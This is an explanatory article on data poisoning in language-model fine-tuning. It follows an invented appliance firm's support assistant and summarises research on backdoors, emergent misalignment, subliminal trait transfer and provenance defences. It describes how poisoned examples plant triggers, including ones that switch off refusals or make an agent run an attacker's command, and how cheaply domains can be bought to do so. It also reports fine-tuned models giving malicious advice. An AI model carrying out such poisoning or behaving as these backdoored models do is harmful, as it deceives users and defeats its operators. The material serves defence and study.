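# Cleaning training data before fine-tuning as a security practice

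## How poisoned data gets into a fine-tuning project

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model, called the base model, on a smaller, chosen dataset to change its behaviour. Organisations use it to give a general model a house style, a fixed output format or the vocabulary of a particular trade. The base model may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, or available only through a provider. Anyone who can slip their own examples into the dataset can also change the resulting model, and doing so deliberately is data poisoning. One defence is data cleaning, which official guidance calls sanitization. The organisation checks its training examples before a run and removes, corrects or holds back the suspect ones.

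### What a training example does to a model

A training example usually consists of a prompt and the answer the model should give. For a shop's support assistant, the prompt might be a customer's question about returning a damaged toaster, and the answer a polite reply with the returns address. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is now winding down, the training data is a text file with one example per line and at least 10 examples. OpenAI's customer uploads the file, and the company uses it to update the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its output.

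The update works through prediction. The model takes in the prompt $x$ and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired answer $y$. The loss for that example is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the desired answer a low probability. The training program works out which way each weight would have to move to reduce the loss, averages the result over a batch of examples, and moves the weights a small step in that direction. After enough steps the model produces answers like those in the file. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, apply the term fine-tuning both to methods that change every weight and to cheaper ones such as LoRA, which trains a small add-on module (an adapter) and leaves the original weights alone.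 Either way the examples set the direction of the update, and nothing in the arithmetic separates a good answer from a planted one.

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so each example counts for more. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 examples, which makes each one 2 per cent of what the model sees in a pass, and reports improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI's figures concern useful learning, not attacks, but they give an idea of how little text it takes to change a model's behaviour. A larger dataset protects less than one might expect, since Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size they trained from scratch.

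### An invented support assistant

A hypothetical firm that sells kitchen appliances fine-tunes an open-weight support assistant every month on 10,000 examples drawn from customer transcripts, answers written by contractors, and a public dataset. This month, 50 of the examples, or 0.5 per cent, are poisoned. Each pairs a question about the same discontinued kettle with an answer that is correct and courteous, except that it gives the attacker's phone number as the helpline. The firm does not know that the poisoned examples exist or which source they came through.

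If the firm trains in batches of 32 and goes through the data once, as Souly and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments, the 10,000 examples will produce 313 updates. If the 50 poisoned examples are scattered at random, about 46 of those updates will include at least one. The clean examples train the model to give good support answers in general, but hardly any mention the discontinued kettle, so they do little to counteract the false number.

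### What poisoning is for, and what it is not

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The practice is older than language models. In 2006, researchers described an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, others showed how to make a spam filter block legitimate mail by training it on spam filled with words from legitimate mail.

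The spam filter attack was what NIST calls availability poisoning, which aims to degrade the model for everybody. If an appliance firm were attacked this way, its assistant would give muddled answers on every subject. Because the damage is broad, ordinary performance measurements usually reveal it.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves its general performance intact. For example, an assistant might work as well as before but wrongly tell anyone who asks that they cannot cancel the extended warranty. A backdoor ties the unwanted behaviour to a trigger, a feature of the input such as a word or phrase, which the attacker can supply once the model is in use. In the invented firm's data, the trigger is the name of the kettle. Genuine customers may type that name too, so the case is close to the border between a backdoor and a targeted attack. The Open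 Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) *Development-time threats* puts targeted poisoning and backdoors in one category, separate from sabotage, which affects regular inputs.

OWASP also explains that backdoors are hard to find because a model contains no code to review for them, people can't interpret its parameters by reading them, and testers mostly try normal cases. Attackers therefore have good reason to keep normal behaviour intact, and apparently they can. *TextCloak* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that a small number of poisoned instruction–response pairs can implant lasting behaviour while largely preserving performance on harmless inputs.

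Some attackers have other goals. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) investigates an attack in which a contributor poisons a small fraction of a shared dataset so that the finished model leaks more of the other contributors' examples. NIST would classify this as a privacy attack. For generative models, NIST also recognises attacks that enable misuse, for instance with a backdoor phrase that switches off a model's refusals.

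Poisoning differs from poor data quality because it is intentional. A July 2026 legal article on Mondaq stresses this distinction because stale or badly labelled data calls for a different investigation, legal analysis and remedy. However, someone checking the data seldom has evidence of intent. A helpline number that a contractor mistyped looks the same as one that an attacker planted, and the firm will want to remove both. A worse model does not prove that there was an attacker either, since Li and colleagues found in their experiments that entirely benign fine-tuning samples could weaken the safety behaviour of safety-trained models.

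Data drift is a change over time in the statistical make-up of the data, with or without an attacker. For example, if the firm launches a new range of blenders, the transcripts will contain more questions about blades. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, gives the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attack. The rule suits attacks that badly damage a model's general performance. It is much less useful against a backdoor, which is meant not to affect anything the firm routinely measures, or against an attacker who adds a few examples every month.

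Prompt injection happens when the model is already in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines it as an input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. It does not change the weights, and its effect lasts only while the text remains in the model's input. Practitioners worry about it more than about poisoning, and OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection first and data and model poisoning fifth, one place lower than in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. Prompt injection can also lead to poisoning, because a firm that trains on logged conversations may turn injected text into training examples.

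An attacker with access to the model file can edit the weights directly or swap in a different model. NIST calls this model poisoning. Checking the training examples will not catch it, since they may all be clean.

### The entry points

In most research on attacks against fine-tuning, according to Li and colleagues, the attacker can add malicious samples to the data but cannot alter the model directly. How hard it is to add those samples in practice, and what evidence this leaves for the defender, depend on where the data comes from.

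Whoever publishes a public dataset controls all of it. An attacker can publish a useful-looking dataset and wait for downloads, break into an honest publisher's account, or contribute a few entries to a collection that accepts them. OWASP adds that an attacker could alter the data on its way to the buyer's storage. The firm that downloads the dataset can read every example and knows the publisher's name, but it can rarely tell who wrote a particular line or why.

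To poison scraped data, an attacker must control a page when it is copied. The attacker may own the site, edit a page open to the public, or buy an expired domain, a method that works even against web-scale datasets. The defender has only the text, the address and, if records are good, the date of copying. The NSA guide adds that no trusted curator has checked web-crawled data for malicious edits, and that no original curated version exists for comparison. A firm that scrapes a few manufacturers' manuals faces less risk than one that takes whatever a crawler collects, though it still depends on the security of those few sites.

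Contractors and labelling vendors are a more direct route because they write the answers themselves. An attacker needs only one writer's job or login. In the invented firm, a single contractor who writes 50 of the month's answers could supply all the poison. Souly and colleagues mention infiltration of outside contractors as a possibility but concede that its practical feasibility is less well studied than that of attacks through the public web, so this example doesn't show how often it happens. The firm's ability to trace answers to their writers depends on its contract with the vendor. If each answer arrives with an identifier for its writer, a reviewer who finds a bad one can check that writer's other answers, which isn't possible if the vendor delivers one merged file. Crowdsourcing makes poisoning easier still because anyone may contribute, and *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*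 describes poisoned contributions that look benign and are difficult to filter out.

User feedback and logged conversations are the easiest route for an attacker, who needs only an account. OpenAI lists logged data among the sources customers can use to build a dataset, and it is the obvious choice for a support assistant. The best-known warning is from 2016, when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because exchanges with trolls had led it to post inflammatory tweets (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). A competent backdoor would be harder to notice than Tay's crude, public failure.

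A customer writes only half of a training example taken from a transcript. The employee or the assistant writes the answer, so the attacker has to coax the desired wording out of them or influence which conversations the firm selects, perhaps through ratings. NIST describes a related method, the clean-label attack, in which the adversary controls the training examples but not their labels. Such attacks typically need more poisoned samples, but NIST considers them the more realistic threat. The firm is comparatively well placed to defend against poisoned transcripts because its own systems hold the account, the times and the whole conversation. Someone who looked could at least see that fifty chats about one obsolete kettle came from accounts opened in the same week. The NSA guide recommends that organisations handle user feedback to the same security standard as training data.

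Fine-tuning datasets now commonly include text generated by another model. In distillation, as OpenAI describes it, developers tune a prompt for a large model until its answers are good, save the answers, keep those that meet their criteria, and train a smaller model on them. To poison the result, an attacker would have to influence the larger model, the prompt, or any documents the larger model uses while answering. This risk is inferred from how the procedure works, since OpenAI presents distillation as a way to build a dataset, not as a security problem. Wrong details don't stand out in the generated text because it is fluent and uniform. A stored record of the prompt and model version is the most useful clue to where such details came from.

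Insiders need write access to the stored data or to the pipeline that prepares it. OWASP says that an insider could carry out several of the attacks that otherwise require a break-in, and the NSA guide tells organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in. Timing matters more with insiders than with any outside source, because an employee can alter the dataset after the firm has screened it. Even good screening would miss 50 answers changed at that point. That leaves only indirect evidence: access logs, version histories, and any difference between the file that a reviewer approved and the file that the training program loaded.

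Finally, someone may have compromised the base model before the firm downloaded it. The attacker has to publish a model or adapter that people want to use, or tamper with one they already trust. NIST cites research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived both the user's own fine-tuning and additional safety training. But when Li and colleagues reran published attacks under uniform conditions, attacks that edit weights directly were less effective on modern open-source models than on the earlier models where they had succeeded. The firm can check who published the model and test how it behaves, but it cannot find a backdoor by inspecting the weights, and cleaning its 10,000 examples does not remove one that is already there. Likewise, if a firm starts each month's run from its own previous version, the effects of one month's poisoned data may persist in the next model even if the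 new data is clean.

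## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

Researchers used to measure the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. This implied that large models would be hard to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker could not plausibly plant even 0.1 per cent of a big web corpus. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text.

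### Poison in a web corpus

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size had runs with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

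The backdoor was crude. After a trigger phrase the model should produce gibberish, and otherwise it should write normally. Researchers can measure this in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, which is not true of many other backdoors. The measure was perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the generated text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were picking among 50 equally likely ones. The team generated text from 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and treated a rise of more than 50 as visible damage.

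The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The strength of the effect varied, however. In the charts published with Anthropic's summary of the study, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240, while the three larger models ended above 400. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished fairly close together.

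Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Packing many of them into the same batch made the attack less efficient, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. When they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the success rate slowly fell from almost 100 per cent. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three cases and drew no general rule.

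### Poison in a fine-tuning set

The more useful experiments for an organisation that fine-tunes models are those on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

The Llama backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when they contained the trigger. Each dataset held ordinary harmless instructions, some harmful requests paired with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests that contained the trigger and were paired with compliant answers. When the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples hardly changed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it.

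With GPT-3.5-turbo, the team planted the switch to German in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Most of the results at 100,000 come from a single run each because those runs were expensive. The training settings made a bigger difference than the amount of clean data. In sets of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

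The authors also fitted a curve to the Llama results. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, the success rate was roughly

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

The exponent $0.86^{\beta}$ shrinks quickly as the number of poisoned examples, $\beta$, grows, so the dataset size, $n$, matters less. At 20 poisoned examples, the curve gives 61 per cent success in a dataset of 1,000 and 49 per cent in one of 100,000. At 50, the figures are 86 and 85 per cent. The curve's shape is more reliable than its exact values, since Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce a different equation. Their corresponding curve for GPT-3.5-turbo reaches 80 per cent at about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, but the actual runs needed 50 or more.

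Standard benchmarks gave no warning. On a set of easy science questions the original Llama scored 95 per cent. The version with 100 poisoned examples scored 75, and a version fine-tuned on the same number of examples without any poison scored 50, so someone choosing between the two on this test would have picked the backdoored model. (Each score rests on 100 questions, and part of the drop came from the fine-tuned models' failure to answer in the multiple-choice format.)

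Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the backdoor's success rate in Llama to nearly zero, but only after 100,000 examples. Targeted retraining needed far fewer. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo worked less than 30 per cent of the time, but the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. The appliance firm from the previous section does not know that its kettle answers are poisoned, so it cannot target them. If it continues training this month's model next month on 10,000 clean examples, it will be using a tenth of the number that worked on Llama.

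### Counting examples instead of percentages

Suppose the firm accepts 0.5 per cent bad examples, which would be a respectable rate for ordinary labelling errors. The number of poisoned examples this permits grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned examples allowed at 0.5 per cent | Share that 250 poisoned examples would make up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 25 per cent |
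| 10,000 | 50 | 2.5 per cent |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.25 per cent |

A rule that allows 0.5 per cent of examples to be poisoned is strict for a dataset of 1,000, where it lets through five. At 10,000 it lets through 50, the lower end of the range in which the GPT-3.5-turbo attacks passed 80 per cent. At 100,000 it lets through 500, several times what those attacks needed. A limit on poison therefore has to be a number of examples. It should also apply to the whole dataset rather than to each delivery, since an attacker who contributes ten examples through each of five sources has contributed 50.

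If a screening check flags a share $r$ of the poisoned examples (its recall), then $P(1-r)$ of the $P$ planted examples remain. With 50 planted and 80 per cent recall, 10 remain, fewer than in any of the GPT-3.5-turbo runs where the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. With 250 planted, the same check leaves 50. It is hard to find 250 poisoned documents among the billions of tokens in a web corpus, but a firm with 10,000 examples can at least look at every one.

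### More complicated behaviour needs more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent, a model that runs commands on a user's computer, run an attacker's command. This is a harder behaviour to implant than gibberish, a change of language or a dropped refusal. They put 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish, in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on 1.4 per cent of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each, though that figure comes from a single run. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, the rate was between about 10 and 93 per cent, depending on the trigger. The backdoor also survived three stages of clean training after pretraining, so defenders cannot count on the fading that Souly and colleagues saw.

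*SilentCall* (2026) tested poisoning of agents during fine-tuning, in 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share, but the number needed was more than ten times higher than in the German experiment, so neither 50 nor 250 is a universal threshold. The firm's false phone number is a short fixed text attached to one product name, which probably makes it relatively easy to implant, but nobody has tested that case.

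The evidence is also limited by model size. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger ones. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is a worrying sign, though the range is narrow. All these experiments also start with the poison already in the training data, and Anthropic considers getting it there the attacker's main difficulty, more than the number of examples needed.

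### Answers that look acceptable

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on flawed code can make it misbehave much more broadly. They trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Flawed code is harder to recognise than a compliant answer to a harmful request, so a hurried reviewer might accept it.

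*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code or presented the insecure code as teaching material. The second control is important because it kept the flawed code and changed only the framing. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that other groups have since reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It also cites a 2026 follow-up in which Betley and colleagues stress that an affected model can still refuse directly harmful requests. A tester who tries only such requests could easily miss the problem.

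*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safety behaviour, as Li and colleagues later found. Emergent misalignment goes further, since the model starts to produce harmful ideas without being asked for them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that training data other than code can also cause misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each. They trained models on one set of answers at a time and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. For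 example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm on average than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to spot the worst examples.

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. They saw misalignment when 25 per cent of the health advice was incorrect (1,500 examples), but only mild misalignment when 75 per cent of the code was insecure (4,500 examples). Because they never varied the size of the set, it is unclear whether the number or the share of incorrect examples mattered. They caution that these figures are not a lower bound. At 5 per cent incorrect data, the models scored zero for misalignment, but an internal signal associated with it had already risen.

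Emergent misalignment is therefore more likely to come from a contractor who does not know the subject and writes a quarter of the answers than from a hidden attacker with 50 examples. The damage was also easy to undo in this case. Thirty-five training steps on correct code, reportedly about 120 examples, almost eliminated it in GPT-4o, and the same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5 per cent of it. Noticing the problem is harder. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions, so a short questionnaire may contain only questions on which the model still behaves well.

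### Data with nothing wrong in it

An expert who read the examples carefully would find the fault in insecure code or bad health advice, but not in the data used for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. In one experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student started to name owls as its favourite animal. The researchers got similar results with computer code and written-out reasoning in place of numbers, and with misalignment in place of a favourite animal.

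van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with 10,000 examples per student. The effect appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma3-4B. It could be very large. After training on numbers from an unmodified teacher, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of answers to a question about its preferred politician, and after numbers from a Trump-favouring teacher it did so in about 78 per cent. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a trait-carrying teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

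Traits also transfer through more natural text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight fine-tuning tasks it introduces, even after a rule-based filter and an LLM judge (a language model that rates examples) had removed references to the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher only paraphrased existing text. Its students' preference for dolphins still rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when it contradicted the preference.

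The effect has limits, and researchers disagree about how firm they are. Ministral8B, the third model that van der Weijden and colleagues tried, showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports no effect in Llama 3.1, and an effect in Qwen only when training used a LoRA adapter rather than full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One Qwen student named wolves in 50 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training and 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent before training.

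The title of their paper may be too strong. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) did report transfer when a Gemma model was fully fine-tuned, although in most of those runs it faded as training continued. Most of the evidence concerns a teacher and student built from the same base model, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites one study in which ordinary language transferred a trait between different architectures, which number lists had mostly failed to do.

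The appliance firm faces this risk if it fine-tunes a model on answers written by another copy of the same model. Reading those answers won't reveal an inherited trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. A firm can do this only if its supplier tells it which model was used.

### When clean data helps the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to dilute poison, and Clarke and colleagues found cases in which it made the poison work. Clarke and colleagues used a teacher model that always answered in German to produce 5,000 number lists for prompts containing the name Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for prompts with other names or no name, the student answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts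 that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so longer training did not explain the result.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the task (continuing numbers) and the name always occur together, so the student has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. Clean lists show the task without the name and without any influence of German, which leaves the name as the only thing that could account for the difference. In a simplified regression model of this, the share of the trait that the student shows in response to the name is

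$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With the authors' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give $L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 76 per cent. The authors chose those constants for illustration and present the model as a hypothesis.

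The effect also appeared with data other than number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, each with a system prompt that asked for the cheating. Under that prompt, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, slightly more than the 4.3 per cent before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with clean ones, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent. Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none.

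Clarke and colleagues used small models, trained nearly all of them with LoRA, and built the data for the purpose. Still, their results suggest that a firm checking a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a trial model and looking for odd behaviour should include the ordinary data that the batch will be mixed with. A trial on the batch alone could come out clean even if the full run would produce a backdoor.

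### What has happened outside laboratories

Some people poison data openly, as a protest against scraping. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, alters artists' images so that image generators trained on them learn false associations. This worked in its developers' experiments. Some website owners run "tarpits" that feed AI crawlers endless pages of generated nonsense. It is not publicly known whether such protests have changed a commercial language model.

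The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. It produced 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to figures cited in La Nación's *Advierten por posibles infiltraciones de propagandas rusas en inteligencias artificiales*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false stories in 33 per cent of cases. When it tested again in January 2026, some chatbots seemed to have improved and others had not.

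A chatbot can look up web pages while it answers, a process called retrieval, and repeat what it finds without any change to its weights. The false answers therefore don't prove that the network poisoned the models' training data, though many readers took them as proof. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that seven of the ten chatbots named specific Pravda articles as their sources, which points to retrieval. So does the explanation La Nación attributes to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, that the propaganda fills "data voids", subjects on which a search returns few results. To show an effect through training, a tester would at least have to repeat the questions with web search switched off and get the same false answers.

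The same problem appears in later studies. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The researchers call the method "RAG poisoning", according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), which means placing false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find when they search. The German broadcaster NDR found a much lower figure for Pravda itself, with chatbots citing the network in 2 of 30 queries.

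Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, which reports the NDR result, adds that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into any model. That misreads Souly and colleagues, who taught models to react to a trigger phrase that appeared nowhere else in the training text. Their experiments do not show how many documents it would take to get a model to repeat a false claim about the war in Ukraine, which has to compete with many accurate articles on the same subject.

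There is better evidence that some people intend to get material into training data. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises leaked plans first reported by Bloomberg. In them, a sanctioned Russian contractor proposed building reference websites to be scraped into AI datasets and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found planted text could get into realistic web-crawling pipelines. Neither source shows that a deployed model learned anything false as a result.

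False claims from web search can still get into a firm's fine-tuning data. If the appliance firm asks a chatbot with web search to draft support answers and saves them as training examples, any false claim the chatbot repeats from a planted page will be in the next training run.

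## Recording where data came from and detecting tampering

Before anyone reads a new batch of training examples, an organisation can check who supplied it and whether anyone has changed it since. Software can do most of this checking without having to recognise poisoned examples, but it relies on records that the organisation has to start keeping on the day the data arrives.

### From delivery to training run

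The first record identifies the data's source. For a batch of contractor answers, the appliance firm would note the vendor, the delivery date and an identifier for the writer of each answer. For a public dataset, it would note the publisher, the release and the download date. This entry begins the data's provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it. The NSA guide recommends keeping provenance in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but cannot alter old ones without being noticed.

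Next, the firm computes a hash of each file and records it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of a phone number in a file of 10,000 examples gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. To check the file a month later, the firm computes its hash again and compares it with the recorded one. If the two differ, the file has changed, though the hashes don't show how. If the firm also hashes every example separately, it can find the altered one.

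A hash stored next to the file offers little protection against an attacker, since anyone who can replace the file can replace the hash too. The firm therefore lists all files and their hashes in a manifest, which a named employee signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed this exact manifest. An attacker who alters both the data and the manifest can't produce a valid signature without the private key, so the firm must store that key separately from the data. Pan similarly argues in *Your Fine-Tuning Corpus Is a Codebase. Stop Shipping It Through a Bucket* that a leaked storage password should not be enough to poison a model.

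Legitimate edits also change the hash. When an employee removes customer names from the transcripts, the NSA guide recommends that the employee sign the revision and that the firm store the new text as a separate entry with a note of the change. The guide acknowledges that a firm may still need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only database.

A second person should approve each change to the training data. OWASP recommends separate author, review and deploy roles for material that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. Pan writes that a colleague normally has to approve a change to program code before it takes effect, whereas many labelling tools save an annotator's work straight into the storage that the training program reads. He would let annotators label data but not add anything to the training set. He also predicts that review will slow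 teams down less than they fear and catch more than they expect, but this is an opinion piece and he offers no measurements.

When training starts, the program recomputes the hashes and checks that someone on an approved list signed the manifest. If either check fails, the NSA guide says to abort the run and audit the whole database. These checks would catch an employee who alters 50 answers after screening, provided the program trains on the same copy it verified.

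Recorded hashes help detect tampering only if someone compares them with the downloaded data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two face-image collections whose publishers supplied hashes. Only one script per collection could verify the hashes.

### A manifest for the support assistant

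A manifest for the firm's 10,000 examples could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "dataset": "support-assistant",
  "version": "2026-09.2",
  "replaces": "2026-09.1",
  "files": [
    { "path": "transcripts.jsonl", "examples": 6000,
      "source": "own chat system", "sha256": "5be1...c07a" },
    { "path": "contractors.jsonl", "examples": 3000,
      "source": "labelling vendor, batch 114", "sha256": "e90d...41f8" },
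    { "path": "public.jsonl", "examples": 1000,
      "source": "public dataset, release 3", "sha256": "07ac...9b32" }
  ],
  "change": "removed customer names from transcripts",
  "changed_by": "editor A",
  "approved_by": "reviewer B"
}
```

The signature goes in a separate file. Each example has its own identifier and, if the firm knows who wrote it, an identifier for the writer. A separate log of training runs records, for each model produced, the dataset version used and the model that training started from.

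Suppose a customer complains in October that the assistant gave out a stranger's number for the discontinued kettle. The firm searches its datasets for the number and finds an example in the contractor file, from batch 114, by writer 31. It compares the example's hash with the one recorded at intake. If they match, the false number was already there when the vendor delivered the batch. If they don't, somebody changed the answer after it reached the firm, and the firm checks the edit log next.

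Here they match. The firm searches everything writer 31 has delivered and finds 50 answers with the same number. It also searches for the number under other writers' names, because one person may hold several accounts. The log of training runs shows that the September model was trained on version 2026-09.2 and that the October run started from the September model. Both are therefore suspect, and the August model is the latest one that the known poison could not have affected.

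Google (2025) expects that such tamper-proof records could help automate a significant fraction of the work after a compromise. Firms that buy data must get these details from the supplier, so Pan advises them to ask labelling vendors for a named individual behind each batch, logs of label edits, and the ability to withdraw one annotator's contributions later. Public datasets often lack even basic documentation. Pan cites a 2024 audit of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licence information missing in more than 70 per cent and wrong in more than 50 per cent.

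### Datasets made of links

Some public datasets contain only links, with a caption or label for each, because storing the content would be too expensive or legally risky. Users download the content from the original websites, perhaps years after the publisher looked at it. If a website's domain has since expired, someone else can buy it and serve different content from the same address. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different content at the same link.

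According to the NSA guide, an attacker can often gain control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for roughly \$1,000, and sometimes for as little as \$60. Both figures are now dated. They come from Carlini and colleagues, who checked which domains had expired in 2022 and priced them in July 2023. At that time, \$60 a year bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. That is about 40,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second.

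The researchers chose the \$1,000 budget to compare datasets. It would have bought at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M, 0.10 per cent of COYO-700M and 0.61 per cent of FaceScrub, a much smaller and older collection of faces. An attack can work with a much smaller share. When the team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent, the model it trained misclassified the targeted picture 60 per cent of the time.

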